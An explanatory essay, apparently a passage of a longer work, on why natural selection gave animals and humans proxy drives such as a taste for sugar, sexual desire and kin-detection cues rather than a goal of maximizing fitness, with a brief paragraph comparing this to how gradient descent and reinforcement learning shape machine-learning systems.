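# Why natural selection installed proxy drives instead of a goal of maximizing fitness

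## Fitness, drives and the question of why they differ

People usually eat ice cream because it tastes good. For most of human prehistory, sugar and fat were scarce, and people who liked them ate more of them and on average left more descendants, who inherited the liking. Eating ice cream can therefore be explained both by people's enjoyment of the taste and by their ancestors' reproductive success, even though they aren't eating it in order to reproduce.

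The same gap appears in most animal behaviour. Natural selection, the process by which heritable traits become more common when their bearers out-reproduce others, favoured whatever spread genes. The animals it produced want food, warmth, sex, rank and the company of kin, but almost none of them wants to spread genes. These desires are *proxy drives*, motivations to seek things that were associated with reproductive success in the ancestral environment, such as sweetness. A *fitness goal*, which hardly ever appeared, would be a desire for reproductive success itself. An animal with a fitness goal would want food and sex only as means to that end.

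### What selection favours

Fitness is the expected contribution of an organism or trait to later generations, compared with its rivals. Biologists often measure it in expected number of offspring, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* does. An animal that lightning kills young was not less fit for that reason, because fitness depends on expected offspring rather than actual offspring. Fitness is also relative, so a trait whose bearers average three offspring will become less common if everyone else averages four.

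Counting only an animal's own offspring leaves out its effect on other relatives. A bird that gives an alarm call draws a little attention to itself and may save a neighbour. With few exceptions, mathematical models of selection before the 1960s could not account for a trait that on average harms its bearer. The British biologist W. D. Hamilton developed a model that could. A gene for parental sacrifice can spread because each offspring has a one-half chance of carrying a copy of it. *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I* (Hamilton, 1964) pointed out that a full sibling has the same chance. A half-sibling has a one-quarter chance and a first cousin a one-eighth chance. These fractions are called coefficients of relatedness, written *r*.

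Hamilton's rule puts the idea into one line. In the form that the philosopher Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, gives it, selection makes a trait more common if and only if

*rb* > *c*,

where *c* is the cost to the actor and *b* the benefit to the recipient, both in units of reproduction. Suppose an alarm call costs the caller 0.1 expected offspring and gains the bird that hears it 0.3. If the hearer is a full sibling, *rb* is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, which exceeds 0.1, and calling spreads. If the hearer is a half-sibling, *rb* is only 0.075 and calling dies out. In general the benefit has to be more than twice the cost for a full sibling, four times for a half-sibling and eight times for a cousin.

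Inclusive fitness is the corresponding quantity for a single organism. It counts the organism's effects on its own reproduction and on that of its relatives, with the effects on relatives weighted by relatedness (*r*). Hamilton calculated it by taking the organism's own reproduction, removing the effects of its neighbours' help or harm, and adding the organism's effects on their reproduction, each multiplied by *r*. For example, a bird would have raised two young without its neighbours' help. If calling to warn a full sibling reduces that number by 0.1 and the sibling's benefit, multiplied by *r*, is 0.15, the bird's inclusive fitness is 2 − 0.1 + 0.15 = 2.05. Removing the neighbours' effects prevents double counting. In an insect colony, Birch notes, the larvae count towards the fitness of the workers that rear them, not that of the queen that laid the eggs.

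Biologists have argued hotly over this accounting. It requires that an animal's reproductive success be a sum of separate contributions, each traceable to one actor, and Birch concedes to the critics that real populations are unlikely to meet this condition exactly. He argues that they meet it approximately when selection is weak, and Hamilton held that weak selection was responsible for complex adaptations. Birch also accepts that the most general version of Hamilton's rule is close to a tautology, more useful for sorting explanations than for making predictions. Neither side assumes that animals have inclusive fitness in mind. Hamilton wrote only that each organism "appears to be attempting to maximize its inclusive fitness", which can be true of an organism that has no such goal.

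### Two answers to one "why"

The zoologist Ernst Mayr gave biologists their standard way of separating the two answers about the ice cream. His example in *Cause and Effect in Biology* (Mayr, 1961) is a warbler that left Mayr's summer place in New Hampshire on the night of 25 August. Mayr gave four causes for its departure. The warbler eats insects and would have starved there in winter. It has a genetic constitution, the product of its species' history, that makes it respond to certain signals, while the screech owl nesting next to it lacks that constitution and stays put. The days had shortened past a threshold, and a cold air mass with northerly winds came through that day. Mayr called the day length and the weather, acting on the bird's physiology, *proximate* causes. He called the winter famine and the genetic history *ultimate* causes, which acted on the warbler's ancestors over thousands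 of generations.

A motive is a proximate cause, so "she eats sweets because they taste good" and "she eats sweets because sugar helped her ancestors reproduce" can both be true, and the second gives no reason to doubt that taste is her real motive. *Cause and effect in biology revisited*, a review written fifty years after Mayr's paper, reports that his account was still widely accepted, though it had bad effects on the field as well as good ones. His view of purpose is the part that matters for motivation. He held that an individual with an inherited program can act purposefully, as a bird does when it sets out south or a male does when he displays to a female, but that a historical process such as natural selection cannot.

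People easily confuse the two levels. In *The Past Explains the Present*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) explained that selection involves feedback, which looks like goal-seeking, so people mistake evolution's supposed goal for the organism's own. They found this mistake among their colleagues. They quote the primatologist Robin Dunbar, who in 1988 attributed the variety of social behaviour within a species to a single deep rule, such as "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity", applied in different circumstances. Another opponent, Austin Hughes, held that any biological explanation of a present behaviour must cite its current contribution to inclusive fitness. Tooby and Cosmides replied that an organism gets its genes at conception, when the selection that shaped those genes is already over. Present conditions can affect which genes do well next, but they cannot have designed the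 animal now living in them. Where behaviour still promotes fitness, it does so because the present happens to resemble the past in the relevant ways.

Two years later the same pair, an anthropologist and a psychologist, summarized this by writing that individual organisms are "best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". An adaptation is a trait that selection built because it helped ancestors to reproduce, and an organism executes it when the trait operates, whether or not it still helps. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, restated the idea for general readers in a 2007 essay, *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, now online at Read the Sequences. The ice cream example is his. A scoop holds more sugar, fat and salt than anything in the ancestral environment, and he remarks that no one whose deliberate aim was to spread their genes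 would eat a cookie unless they were starving. Yudkowsky separates the physical make-up of a taste bud, which is all that is present in the tongue, from its cause (generations of ancestors who liked sugar and reproduced) and from its consequences today, which may include getting fat and having fewer children. *Adaptation Executors*, a later summary by Yudkowsky and Grognor, adds that if taste tracked fitness, people on a diet with too many calories and too few micronutrients would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting, which does not happen.

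Defenders of the older view could reply that organisms do maximize the fitness they *expect*, but their expectations are out of date. Eating the cheeseburger would then be an error of belief and no evidence about motive, just as a chess program can choose its moves to win and still lose. This explanation works tolerably for taste, since the eater may know nothing about nutrition, but it works badly for contraception, because people who use a condom know that it lowers their chance of conceiving and use it for that reason. One can still insist that some hidden expectation of fitness guides them, but then no behaviour could count against the theory.

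### Reflexes, drives and goals

The word "want" covers several mechanisms. A *reflex* ties a fixed response to a stimulus, as when bright light narrows the pupil. The economists Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, consider the extreme case, an automaton with a built-in action for every situation it could perceive. They admit they are speculating, but they doubt that evolution could have brought humans close to this design, since the list of actions would be immense and an animal able to draw inferences would probably do better.

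A *drive* leaves the response open. It makes some states attractive or unpleasant, and the animal learns what brings them about. Yudkowsky describes the taste bud as a molecular sensor connected to reinforcement circuitry, the nerve pathways that make an animal more likely to repeat actions that were just rewarded. The sensor makes the eater want more food of that sort but doesn't determine how she gets it. A person can therefore satisfy a very old drive by walking to a freezer, even though no ancestor could have passed down a reflex for doing so. Inheritance can even leave the object of a drive partly open. Mayr contrasts the gosling, which will take the first moving thing it can follow as its parent, with the young cowbird, which grows up in another species' nest and then seeks out cowbirds although it has never seen one.

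In this argument, a *goal* belongs to a planner, which represents an outcome, has beliefs about what leads to it and chooses its actions accordingly. Tooby and Cosmides use the term differently, calling a mechanism goal-seeking if it regulates behaviour by feedback until some internally represented state comes about. A drive to stay warm could meet that definition. But a planner also stops valuing a means when it learns that the means doesn't serve its goal. Rayo and Robson give money as an example of something people want for the sake of other things. Someone who learned that her banknotes were worthless would stop caring about them, whereas someone who learns that ice cream will do nothing for her descendants still likes it.

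Humans plan constantly, and much of that planning serves their drives. Someone who wants ice cream may look up a shop's opening hours, work out a route and check that they can afford it. The ability to pursue distant goals therefore does not by itself give anyone the goal of maximizing fitness, and an explanation of proxy drives that relies on animals being unable to plan would not account for humans.

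### The puzzle as economists put it

The puzzle is sharper for economists than for biologists because economic models separate an agent's beliefs about what leads to what from its utility function, which gives each outcome a number according to how much the agent wants it. If evolutionary success is measured in descendants, the obvious design is to put descendants in the utility function and leave the rest to beliefs. We would then eat because we understood that eating helps us survive and reproduce, and enjoyment would play no part. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) therefore ask in *Information, evolution and utility*, "why do people have utility for anything else?" Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, ask the same question in terms of production: if offspring are the final good and food is an intermediate one, why care about food?

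Samuelson and Swinkels prove, within their model, that an agent who fully understood the causes and probabilities in its world would do strictly better if it wanted only descendants than if it also wanted food and sex. Proxy drives must therefore make up for some shortfall in the agent or reflect some limit on what selection could build. The drives can also conflict with a concern for offspring. Rayo and Robson point to the demographic transition, when incomes rose and birth rates fell, as evidence that people readily give up expected children for other kinds of consumption. That evidence is only suggestive, because parents with fewer children can do more for each, which in some conditions leaves more descendants in the end.

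Researchers have offered at least five explanations of why animals have proxy drives and no fitness goal.

- Ancestral brains had no means of representing anything as abstract as reproductive success, so no motivation could take it as its object.
- Offspring arrive too rarely and too late for an animal to learn from them which of its actions were good ones, as Robson and Robalino argue.
- An inherited taste can steer an individual correctly where it lacks the relevant knowledge, because selection adjusted the taste over many generations in which food, for instance, reliably helped.
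- Small mutations can easily strengthen an urge or attach it to a detectable cue, whereas, as Samuelson and Swinkels observe, it is vastly harder to build in the knowledge that a random sexual encounter leads to a birth about 2 per cent of the time.
- Selection acts on what an animal does and what comes of it, so a motive aimed at fitness gains nothing over a cruder one that produces the same behaviour.

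These five explanations can all be true together. Brains may have been unable to represent the concept of fitness, and births may also have been too rare to learn from. Either fact would have been enough to keep selection from favoring a fitness goal, so it is hard to say how much each contributed in animals. In other circumstances, some of the explanations could apply without the others. The first would not apply to a creature that could represent reproductive success, but the other four still might.

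### Training a machine on results

Engineers who build machine-learning systems also shape behaviour by its results, so they face the same puzzle. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are usually set by *gradient descent*. The training program measures the network's error on some examples, works out which direction to change each parameter to reduce that error, moves every parameter a small step that way, and repeats this many times. Language models first go through *pretraining*, in which the error is the model's failure to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. Many then go through *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks, a rule called the *reward function* scores the attempts, and the updates make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reward in this sense is a number that the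 training program uses to change parameters. This definition leaves open whether the trained system ends up seeking reward or something that merely went along with reward during training, much as the history of sugar leaves open what the person with the ice cream is after.

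## How taste and sexual desire are triggered by sensory cues

The sugar in ice cream activates a protein receptor on taste cells in the tongue and palate. The receptor has two parts, T1R2 and T1R3. The taste cells then signal the brain through circuits. *The Gut-Brain Axis Mediates Sugar Preference* (Tan, Sisti and colleagues, 2020) describes these circuits as hardwired, so an animal needs no experience to find sweetness attractive. The same is true of human babies. In the 1970s Jacob Steiner put drops of sweet, sour and bitter liquid on newborns' tongues before their first feed. Sweet drops relaxed their faces and made them suck and lick their lips, while bitter drops made them gape and grimace. Babies born without most of the forebrain reacted in much the same way, so the reaction can't depend on any belief about food.

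### A separate sugar signal from the gut

Taste alone does not explain why mice prefer sugar to an equally sweet liquid without sugar. Tan and colleagues offered mice two bottles, one of glucose and one of the artificial sweetener acesulfame K, at concentrations the mice found equally attractive. At first the mice drank from both at similar rates, but their preference shifted within a day, and by 48 hours they drank almost entirely from the sugar bottle. Mice without a working sweet receptor made the same switch, although they could taste neither liquid as sweet. They must have learned which bottle to choose from something that happened after they swallowed.

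The sugar signal starts in the upper intestine, where a transporter protein, SGLT1, detects glucose. It travels along the vagus nerve to the brainstem, where a group of neurons responds to sugar but not to sweetener. When researchers silenced those neurons in mice, the animals still chose sweet liquids over water, but they never came to prefer sugar to sweetener. To create a preference, the researchers engineered mice in which a drug would switch the same neurons on, and added the drug to whichever flavour, grape or cherry, the mice liked less. Their preference for that flavour rose from 18 to 61 per cent, compared with a rise from 19 to 21 per cent in ordinary mice that drank the drug.

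An animal is born liking certain tastes, and it also learns to prefer foods based on what they do in its gut. Tan and colleagues found that the gut signal behind this learning responds to a particular kind of molecule rather than to nourishment, which would be more closely tied to fitness. Mice came to prefer MDG, a close relative of glucose that the body cannot use for energy, just as they did glucose. They developed no preference for fructose, which supplies energy but is not carried by the transporter SGLT1.

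That may understate the role of energy. In *Sugar Metabolism Regulates Flavor Preferences and Portal Glucose Sensing*, a 2018 study, mice developed much stronger preferences for flavours that accompanied glucose in the stomach than for those that accompanied MDG, a glucose analogue they can't metabolize. Glucose in the vein that runs from the gut to the liver also raised dopamine in the brain's reward circuits, but MDG did not. Mice therefore seem to have at least one more signal, which depends on metabolizing the sugar.

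Researchers also disagree about whether the sugar signal travels from gut to brain through the vagus nerve. Several groups cut the nerve below the diaphragm and found that mice or rats could still learn to prefer flavours paired with glucose, according to the review *Learning of food preferences*. But Tan and colleagues prevented mice from learning the preference by silencing the nerve's sensory neurons. Buchanan, Rupprecht and colleagues (2022), in *The preference for sugar over sweetener depends on a gut sensor cell*, added evidence that the nerve is involved. They threaded a flexible optical fibre into the intestines of mice and used light to silence the cells that pass sugar signals to the vagus. The mice had already learned to prefer table sugar to the sweetener sucralose. With the cells silenced, sugar made up 58.9 per cent of what they drank, against 90.8 per cent in littermates whose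 cells did not respond to the light. The preference returned when the light was turned off.

The gut has separate sensors for fat. *Gut–brain circuits for fat preference* reports that mice without SGLT1 lose the vagal response to sugar but keep the response to fat. Mice apparently respond to several cues that each went along with nourishment, rather than to a single measure of how nourishing their food is.

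### How selection fits a taste to a diet

Cats are indifferent to sugar, and Li, Li and colleagues (2005) found a likely reason in *Pseudogenization of a Sweet-Receptor Gene Accounts for Cats' Indifference toward Sugar*. The cat's gene for T1R2, one of the two proteins that form the sweet receptor, is missing 247 base pairs, the units of DNA. This deletion garbles the instructions after it and cuts the protein short. All six cats they checked had it, and so did a tiger and a cheetah. The gene for the other protein, T1R3, is intact, and cats still respond to amino acids, the components of protein.

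Li and colleagues could not tell whether the sweet-taste gene stopped working before or after the ancestors of cats gave up plants. If it stopped working afterwards, the taste was already useless, and selection was no longer removing mutations that damaged the gene. If it stopped working before, the loss may have helped shift them towards meat. Comparisons with other species support a link with diet, but not a strict one. Several lineages of meat-eaters lost sweet taste independently, yet the Canadian otter and the ferret, which also live on meat, have kept an intact gene, as *A Matter of Taste* points out. According to *From the ultrasonic to the infrared*, which covers 42 species of bat, selection has preserved the gene in all but the three that drink blood.

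Hummingbirds evolved a new way to taste sugar. Birds lack T1R2, probably because a dinosaur ancestor lost it, and chickens show no preference for sugar. Hummingbirds, however, live on nectar. *Evolution of sweet taste perception in hummingbirds* (Baldwin, Toda and colleagues, 2014) showed that they detect sugar with what used to be a savoury receptor, made of T1R3 and another protein, T1R1. In chickens, and in the insect-eating swifts that are hummingbirds' closest relatives, this receptor responds to amino acids but not to sugar. Baldwin and colleagues spliced hummingbird segments into the chicken's T1R3 and found 19 scattered changes that together made the receptor sensitive to sugar. None of the smaller sets they tried had the same effect, and T1R1 had changed too. A later study, *Synergism, Bifunctionality, and the Evolution of a Gradual Sensory Trade-off*, reconstructed ancestral receptors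 and concluded that the response to sugar arose at least 22 million years ago, after hummingbirds and swifts had separated.

Hummingbirds mostly choose liquids that activate their sweet taste receptor. Captive ruby-throated hummingbirds drank erythritol, which activates the receptor but does not nourish them, as readily as sucrose. They strongly preferred sucrose to aspartame, which tastes sweet to people but does not activate the hummingbird receptor. They also stopped drinking plain water within three or four licks, about a quarter of a second, which is too fast for a signal from the gut. Wild hummingbirds reject sucralose even though it activates the receptor, so other taste receptors must also affect their choices.

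These cases suggest that selection can fit a drive to a new diet by changing the sensor that triggers it. The savoury receptor was presumably already connected to liking in the hummingbirds' insect-eating ancestors. If so, changing which molecules activated it was enough to give the birds an appetite for nectar, and they didn't need to know what nectar would do for them. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue more generally in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* that it was easier for genes to connect a taste to an existing reward system than to connect a concept such as nutrition.

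### Sweetness without sugar

Non-caloric sweeteners activate the sweet receptor on the tongue but do not produce the gut signal that makes mice prefer sugar. Buchanan and colleagues found that sugar excites the vagus nerve through the chemical messenger glutamate, while sucralose excites it through T1R3 and a different messenger. When they blocked glutamate signalling in the intestine, sugar's share of what mice drank fell from 82.4 to 44.0 per cent. When they used light to excite the gut's sensor cells each time a mouse drank sucralose, the mice drank more of it.

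The evidence in people is more limited and less consistent. In an experiment by Frank and colleagues, described in *Neural Mechanisms and Alterations of Sweet Sensing*, participants could not tell matched solutions of sucrose and sucralose apart. Both activated the brain's main taste pathway, but only sucrose activated the dopamine regions of the midbrain. In *Brain and physiological responses to flavored waters with different sweeteners* (Smeets, Veit and colleagues, 2026), thirty healthy adults drank half a litre of plain water or of flavoured water with either 25 grams of sucrose or one of several substitutes. Half an hour later, blood flow in one of those midbrain regions was about 8 per cent lower after sucrose than after water, sucralose or monk fruit extract. The two results need not conflict, because the first concerns the moment of tasting and the second the period after a whole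 drink, but neither can safely be read as a measure of how satisfied people were.

Studies also disagree about how non-caloric sweeteners affect appetite. Chakravartti, Jann and colleagues (2025), in *Non-caloric sweetener effects on brain appetite regulation*, studied the hypothalamus, which regulates hunger. Compared with sugar, sucralose increased activity there and left people hungrier, according to the university's account, Abrams (2025), in *Calorie-free sweeteners can disrupt the brain's appetite signals*. Smeets and colleagues, one of whom worked for Tate & Lyle, the company that made their drinks, found no difference between drinks in that region. Their dose may be the reason, since earlier studies that saw activity there fall after sugar mostly used 75 grams. They also cite extensive evidence that drinks with non-caloric sweeteners affect people's weight and energy intake about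 as much as water does, so the missing gut signal doesn't seem to drive people to make up the calories elsewhere. The mouse circuit may not influence human choices as much. *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children?*, a review from October 2026, gives that warning about children.

People who put sucralose in their coffee usually know that it provides no energy, and often choose it for that reason. They want the sweetness without the energy that made a liking for sweetness useful to their ancestors.

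### Beetles and beer bottles

Sexual desire depends on cues in a similar way. The best-known animal example is a large golden-brown jewel beetle in Western Australia. Males fly a metre or two above the ground looking for females, which are bigger and cannot fly. According to Australian Geographic's *Australia's beer-loving jewel beetle*, the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz saw two males land on a discarded beer bottle and try to mate with it in September 1981. They found two more males nearby, each on another bottle.

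Gwynne and Rentz followed this up with a small experiment, published in 1983. They set out four of the bottles on open ground, and within half an hour two of them had attracted beetles. Six males mounted bottles, and none left until the researchers removed it. The bottles were brown and shiny, with rows of small bumps near the base that reflected light much as the female's wing cases do. A wine bottle of a different brown attracted no males, according to Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize WINNER*. Gwynne told Australian Geographic, in *Nature mimics*, that males keep trying to mate with the bottles until the desert sun or foraging ants kill them.

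Biologists call something like the bottle a *supernormal stimulus*, an artificial object that provokes a stronger response than the natural object the response evolved for. Some birds, for example, prefer an exaggerated artificial egg to their own, and ice cream plausibly has a similar effect on human taste. The beetles' mounting of bottles shows that a male will respond to colour and texture when nothing else about a female is present. It doesn't show that he would choose a bottle over a live female, which the term strictly requires.

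Brewers later switched to darker bottles without the bumps, but the beetles kept making mistakes. *Fluoro orange the new red light symbol for randy beetles* (Mitchell, 2016) reports that rangers putting up road signs in Kalbarri National Park saw dozens of males trying to mate with fluorescent orange equipment, such as traffic cones and safety vests. A park manager guessed that the material reflects light as a female's wing cases do, but the rangers had yet to test this. The beetles survive as a species largely because most of the bush contains no bottles. There, the male's rule still works, and his inability to check whether an object can lay eggs does him no harm.

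### Sex without conception

Unlike a beetle that tries to mate with a bottle, people who use contraception know that it prevents conception. Vasectomy is a good test of whether men want sex as a means to having children, because it removes the chance of conception without changing a man's hormones, his partner or the sensations of sex. If men did want sex for that reason, their desire should fade after the operation. Researchers have generally found that desire and frequency of sex hold steady or rise a little. Couples who choose a vasectomy aren't typical, since most already have the children they want and are glad to stop worrying about pregnancy. But relief at no longer being able to reproduce is hard to reconcile with a goal of maximizing fitness. The contraceptive pill is a worse test because it alters hormones, and some women who take it report less desire.

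Sexual desire tracks fertility to some extent. In diary studies, women who don't use hormonal contraception tend to report somewhat more desire around ovulation. Hormones can account for this rise without a woman thinking about conception or knowing which day of her cycle it is, and she can feel it and still use a condom.

Sperm donation lets a man reproduce without sex, so a man whose goal was to maximize his fitness would be eager to donate. British rules allow one donor's sperm to create children in up to ten families. He could have more children than almost any man he knows without paying to raise them, and the clinic would compensate him for his visits. Yet few men volunteer, and British clinics import much of the sperm they use. Donors are scarce partly because clinics turn away most applicants and some men dislike the thought of grown offspring tracing them. Donors mostly say that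 they want to help childless people or earn some money, though some mention passing on their genes. The case of one Dutch donor, whatever his motive, gives an idea of how many children other men could have this way. He had fathered more than 500 by the time a court in The Hague ordered him to stop in 2023.

### The wish for children

Many people, however, want children independently of wanting sex. They stop using contraception in order to conceive, spend years and savings on fertility treatment, and can be devastated if they fail. This desire is the most serious objection to the claim that humans have only proxy drives. It could be another proxy drive, triggered by cues as hunger is. It could also be an aim that people learn from those around them, or a fitness goal after all.

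There is good evidence for a drive to have children. Melanie Glocker and colleagues altered photographs of infants to give them rounder faces, higher foreheads and bigger eyes, and students who saw these versions felt more inclined to look after the babies. Wanting to care for an existing baby is not quite the same as wanting to have one. The psychologists Gary and Sandra Brase studied something closer to that, "baby fever", a sudden longing for a child. The longing rose with pleasant exposure to babies, such as their sight and smell, and fell with unpleasant exposure, such as tantrums and dirty nappies. It also depended on what people thought they would have to give up. Women reported it more often than men, but men reported it too. The evidence is self-reported, so it can't establish that the longing is inborn, but the longing seems much like an appetite because the smell of a baby can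 strengthen it.

The number of children people want seems to depend more on learning. In European surveys, most people say the ideal family has about two children, which would have seemed low to their great-great-grandparents. In Brazil, Eliana La Ferrara and colleagues compared areas that received the Globo television network at different times. Globo's soap operas showed mostly small families, and women had fewer children after the signal arrived. Births are an imperfect measure of how many children women want, but better access to contraception would not explain why the fall followed the arrival of a television signal.

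People's choices about having children fit a nurturing drive, shaped by what they learn about families, better than they fit a goal of maximizing fitness. The best evidence for a fitness goal is that people who need fertility treatment usually try for a genetically related child before they consider donated eggs or adoption, and a nurturing drive doesn't fully explain how strong this preference is. But a fitness goal would affect other choices as well. By Hamilton's arithmetic, two extra nieces or nephews count for as much as one extra child, so a woman who could not conceive might be satisfied with paying her sister to have two more children. Hardly anyone thinks this way. People want to bring up a child of their own, many stop at two when they could afford a third, and those who adopt don't usually feel that they should have raised genetic relatives instead.

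It would make sense for the wish to have children to be strong in some people and weak or absent in others. Before reliable contraception, sexual desire produced babies whether or not anyone planned them, and attachment to infants helped keep them alive, so a separate wish to conceive would have added little to reproductive success. Now that people can have sex without conceiving, those who strongly want children will tend to have more of them. If the strength of that wish is partly heritable, selection should be favouring it today.

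## How people and animals detect kin and seek status

A taste for sugar depends on a receptor that sugar activates, but no sense organ detects kinship or status in the same way. The drives to help siblings more than most friends, to avoid sex with siblings, and to care a great deal about how others regard us must therefore depend on indirect evidence.

Some animals have fairly direct evidence of kinship. *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families* describes rodents that adjust how friendly or hostile they are to relatives even when they grew up apart, possibly by comparing smells or looks. People can also identify relatives from physical cues better than chance. But in the blended families in the study, living together influenced sibling relations more than shared genes did.

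### Two cues for siblings

People have two evolutionary reasons to tell siblings from other children. Under Hamilton's rule, selection can favor helping a full sibling even when the benefit is too small to favor giving the same help to a cousin or a stranger. Children of close relatives are also more likely to inherit two copies of the same harmful gene, so a tendency to avoid sex with siblings would have spread.

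Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, proposed that the brain keeps an estimate of relatedness, or kinship index, for each familiar person and uses this one estimate to control both generosity and sexual aversion. They argued that children can't learn from scratch which cues predict relatedness, because they would already have to know who their relatives were.

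One proposed cue is seeing one's own mother care for a newborn, who for most of human history was almost certainly a sibling. Younger children can't have seen their older siblings as newborns, so they need a second cue, which is the number of years two children live together while their parents are looking after them.

To test this, Lieberman and her colleagues gave questionnaires to more than 600 people, most of them around twenty. Some reported how many favours they had done for each sibling in the past month and how willing they would be to donate a kidney. Others rated or ranked their disgust at the thought of sexual contact with a sibling, or ranked sex and marriage between a brother and sister among 19 moral wrongs. The researchers counted the first cue as present if someone had lived with a sibling since the sibling's birth and was certain the two of them had the same biological mother;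 they did not ask about memories of newborn care.

The table gives the correlation between years of living together and each measure, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| Measure | Without the newborn cue | With the newborn cue |
|---|---|---|
| Helping (favours and kidney) | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Moral opposition to sibling incest | 0.38 | −0.01 |
| Disgust, ranked | 0.33 | −0.10 |
| Disgust, rated (men only) | 0.24 | −0.18 |

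People who lacked the newborn cue were more generous to a sibling, and more averse to incest, the longer they had lived together. People who had the cue showed high generosity and aversion regardless of how long they had lived together. Without the cue, siblings needed roughly 14 to 18 years together to reach the same level. The similar pattern across such different measures is the best evidence for a single underlying estimate, although for moral opposition the contrast between the two columns could be chance.

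Perhaps close, traditional families stay together longer and also disapprove more of incest. Lieberman and colleagues replied that moral opposition rose with years spent living with an opposite-sex sibling but not a same-sex one, a difference that family values would not produce. However, *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion* reports nearly the reverse in a small sample, where disgust and moral judgment varied with years spent with a same-sex sibling but not an opposite-sex one. This result makes the reply weaker than it looked in 2007.

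Step-siblings and adopted siblings offer a better test, because people know they don't share parents with them. Among people with an older step or adopted sibling, years together still correlated with helping (0.38, from 22 pairs) and with men's disgust (0.47, from 16 pairs), though these samples are small. Step-siblings who have lived together longer have also had more time to become friends, which could explain the helping but probably not the disgust.

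Conscious belief mattered more for generosity than for sexual aversion. Among younger siblings who had lived with an older one for equally long, those who believed they were more closely related helped more but were no more averse to incest. People can evidently choose whether to treat an adopted brother as family more easily than they can choose whether to find him attractive.

### Brides adopted as babies

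The Finnish anthropologist Edward Westermarck proposed in 1891 that people who live closely together from early childhood feel little sexual attraction to each other later, whether or not they are related. Researchers can't assign babies to families to test this *Westermarck effect*, so they have looked for societies that raised unrelated children together.

In Taiwan, until the mid-twentieth century, many families adopted a baby girl and raised her as a future wife for their son. Anthropologists call this a minor marriage. In a major marriage, the couple usually met on their wedding day. *Reformulating (Yet Again) the Incest Avoidance Problem* draws on more than 20,000 marriages that Wolf reconstructed from household registers kept by the Japanese colonial government. Compared with wives in major marriages, wives who had joined their husband's family at an early age had 40 per cent lower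 fertility and were three times as likely to divorce. According to relatives and neighbours of 551 women, those who married a childhood companion were more than twice as likely to have affairs.

The effect was weaker the older the girl was when she arrived. Women who met their husbands before their first birthday had about 185 births per thousand years of marriage, compared with 229 for those who met them at three and 265 at ten.

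Critics have suggested other reasons why these marriages went badly. Adoption may have harmed the girls, their new families may have favoured the son, and minor marriages carried less prestige and property. Poverty in the girls' birth families is an unlikely explanation. Science News' *Mother and Child Disunion* reports that Wolf found from tax records that rich and poor families alike had given away about two-thirds of their daughters by the age of 15.

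In Wolf's data, girls who arrived as infants had equally low fertility whether the boy was a baby or seven years old, but higher fertility if he was eight or more. The harm of adoption doesn't easily explain this difference, because all these girls had gone through the same adoption. But a boy of eight or more was already at school and would have played with them less. The evidence is thin, since fertility fell again when the boy was eleven or older, a group in which Wolf had few marriages to count. Births and divorces are also indirect measures of desire.

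Researchers disagree about which years together matter. Wolf thinks that association before the age of three has the strongest effect, and that the effect depends on the younger partner's age when the two first meet. Lieberman and colleagues found that the total number of years together predicted most of their measures better than the age at which those years began. *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?* (Luo, 2011) partly supports Wolf. It found that men without the newborn cue felt more averse to sibling incest if they and their sister were less than about three years apart in age.

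### The dispute over the kibbutz

Israeli kibbutzim, or collective farms, used to raise children communally in small groups of the same age. The anthropologist Joseph Shepher found no marriages within these groups among 2,769 marriages of people who had grown up on kibbutzim, according to his 1971 abstract, reproduced in PsychTable's *Incest Avoidance*. In the one kibbutz he studied closely, he also found no sexual activity between native adolescents of the same group, although nobody had forbidden it.

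Marriage records don't show whether kibbutz peers were attracted to each other. Shor and Simchai (2009), in *Incest Avoidance, the Incest Taboo, and Social Cohesion*, interviewed people who had grown up in kibbutz peer groups and found that attraction to peers was quite common and aversion rare. They suggest that people held back because a romance, or its end, could disrupt a close group that members hadn't chosen to join and couldn't easily leave. After Maryanski, Sanderson and Russell criticized this argument, Shor and Simchai (2012) defended it in *Exposing the Myth of Sexual Aversion in the Israeli Kibbutzim*. But in other researchers' questionnaires, kibbutz peers who had lived together longer reported more generosity towards each other and more sexual aversion.

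Shor and Simchai are right that lower fertility or an absence of marriages doesn't amount to disgust. Their own explanation works less well in Taiwan, where the family had arranged the match and wanted grandchildren from it, so sex between the couple would have strengthened the household. Overall, the evidence fits weaker attraction between people who grew up together better than it fits a strong aversion.

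### Why warblers feed cuckoos

The Taiwanese couples were unrelated, so if living together did dampen their desire, they were mistakenly responding to each other as kin. Some birds make a more harmful mistake about kin. A common cuckoo lays an egg in a reed warbler's nest, and soon after hatching, the cuckoo chick pushes the warblers' own eggs or chicks out of the nest. The warblers keep feeding the cuckoo until it is several times their size.

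Nicholas Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble found that warblers bring a cuckoo chick so much food partly because its rapid begging call sounds like a whole brood of warblers. When the researchers put a single blackbird or thrush chick of similar size in a nest, the warblers brought it less food than they would bring a cuckoo, but they brought as much when a loudspeaker next to the nest played cuckoo calls. Parents seem to follow a simple rule of feeding whatever begs in the nest and bringing more food when the begging is more intense.

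The rule of feeding every chick in the nest can survive because a more selective rule would also make mistakes. Suppose that cuckoos take over 5 of every 100 nests, that a normal brood produces three fledglings, and that parents who abandon a nest can start again and raise one. Parents who feed every chick raise 95 × 3 = 285 fledglings. Parents who abandon any chick that looks wrong gain one fledgling for each of the five cuckoos they reject, but lose two each time they abandon a brood of their own. If they abandon 5 of their 95 healthy broods, they raise only 280. They raise more than 285 only if they abandon two or fewer.

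Learning to recognize chicks could be even worse. Arnon Lotem pointed out that a young warbler might learn what its chicks look like from its first brood. If the only chick in that brood was a cuckoo, the bird would reject its own chicks in later years.

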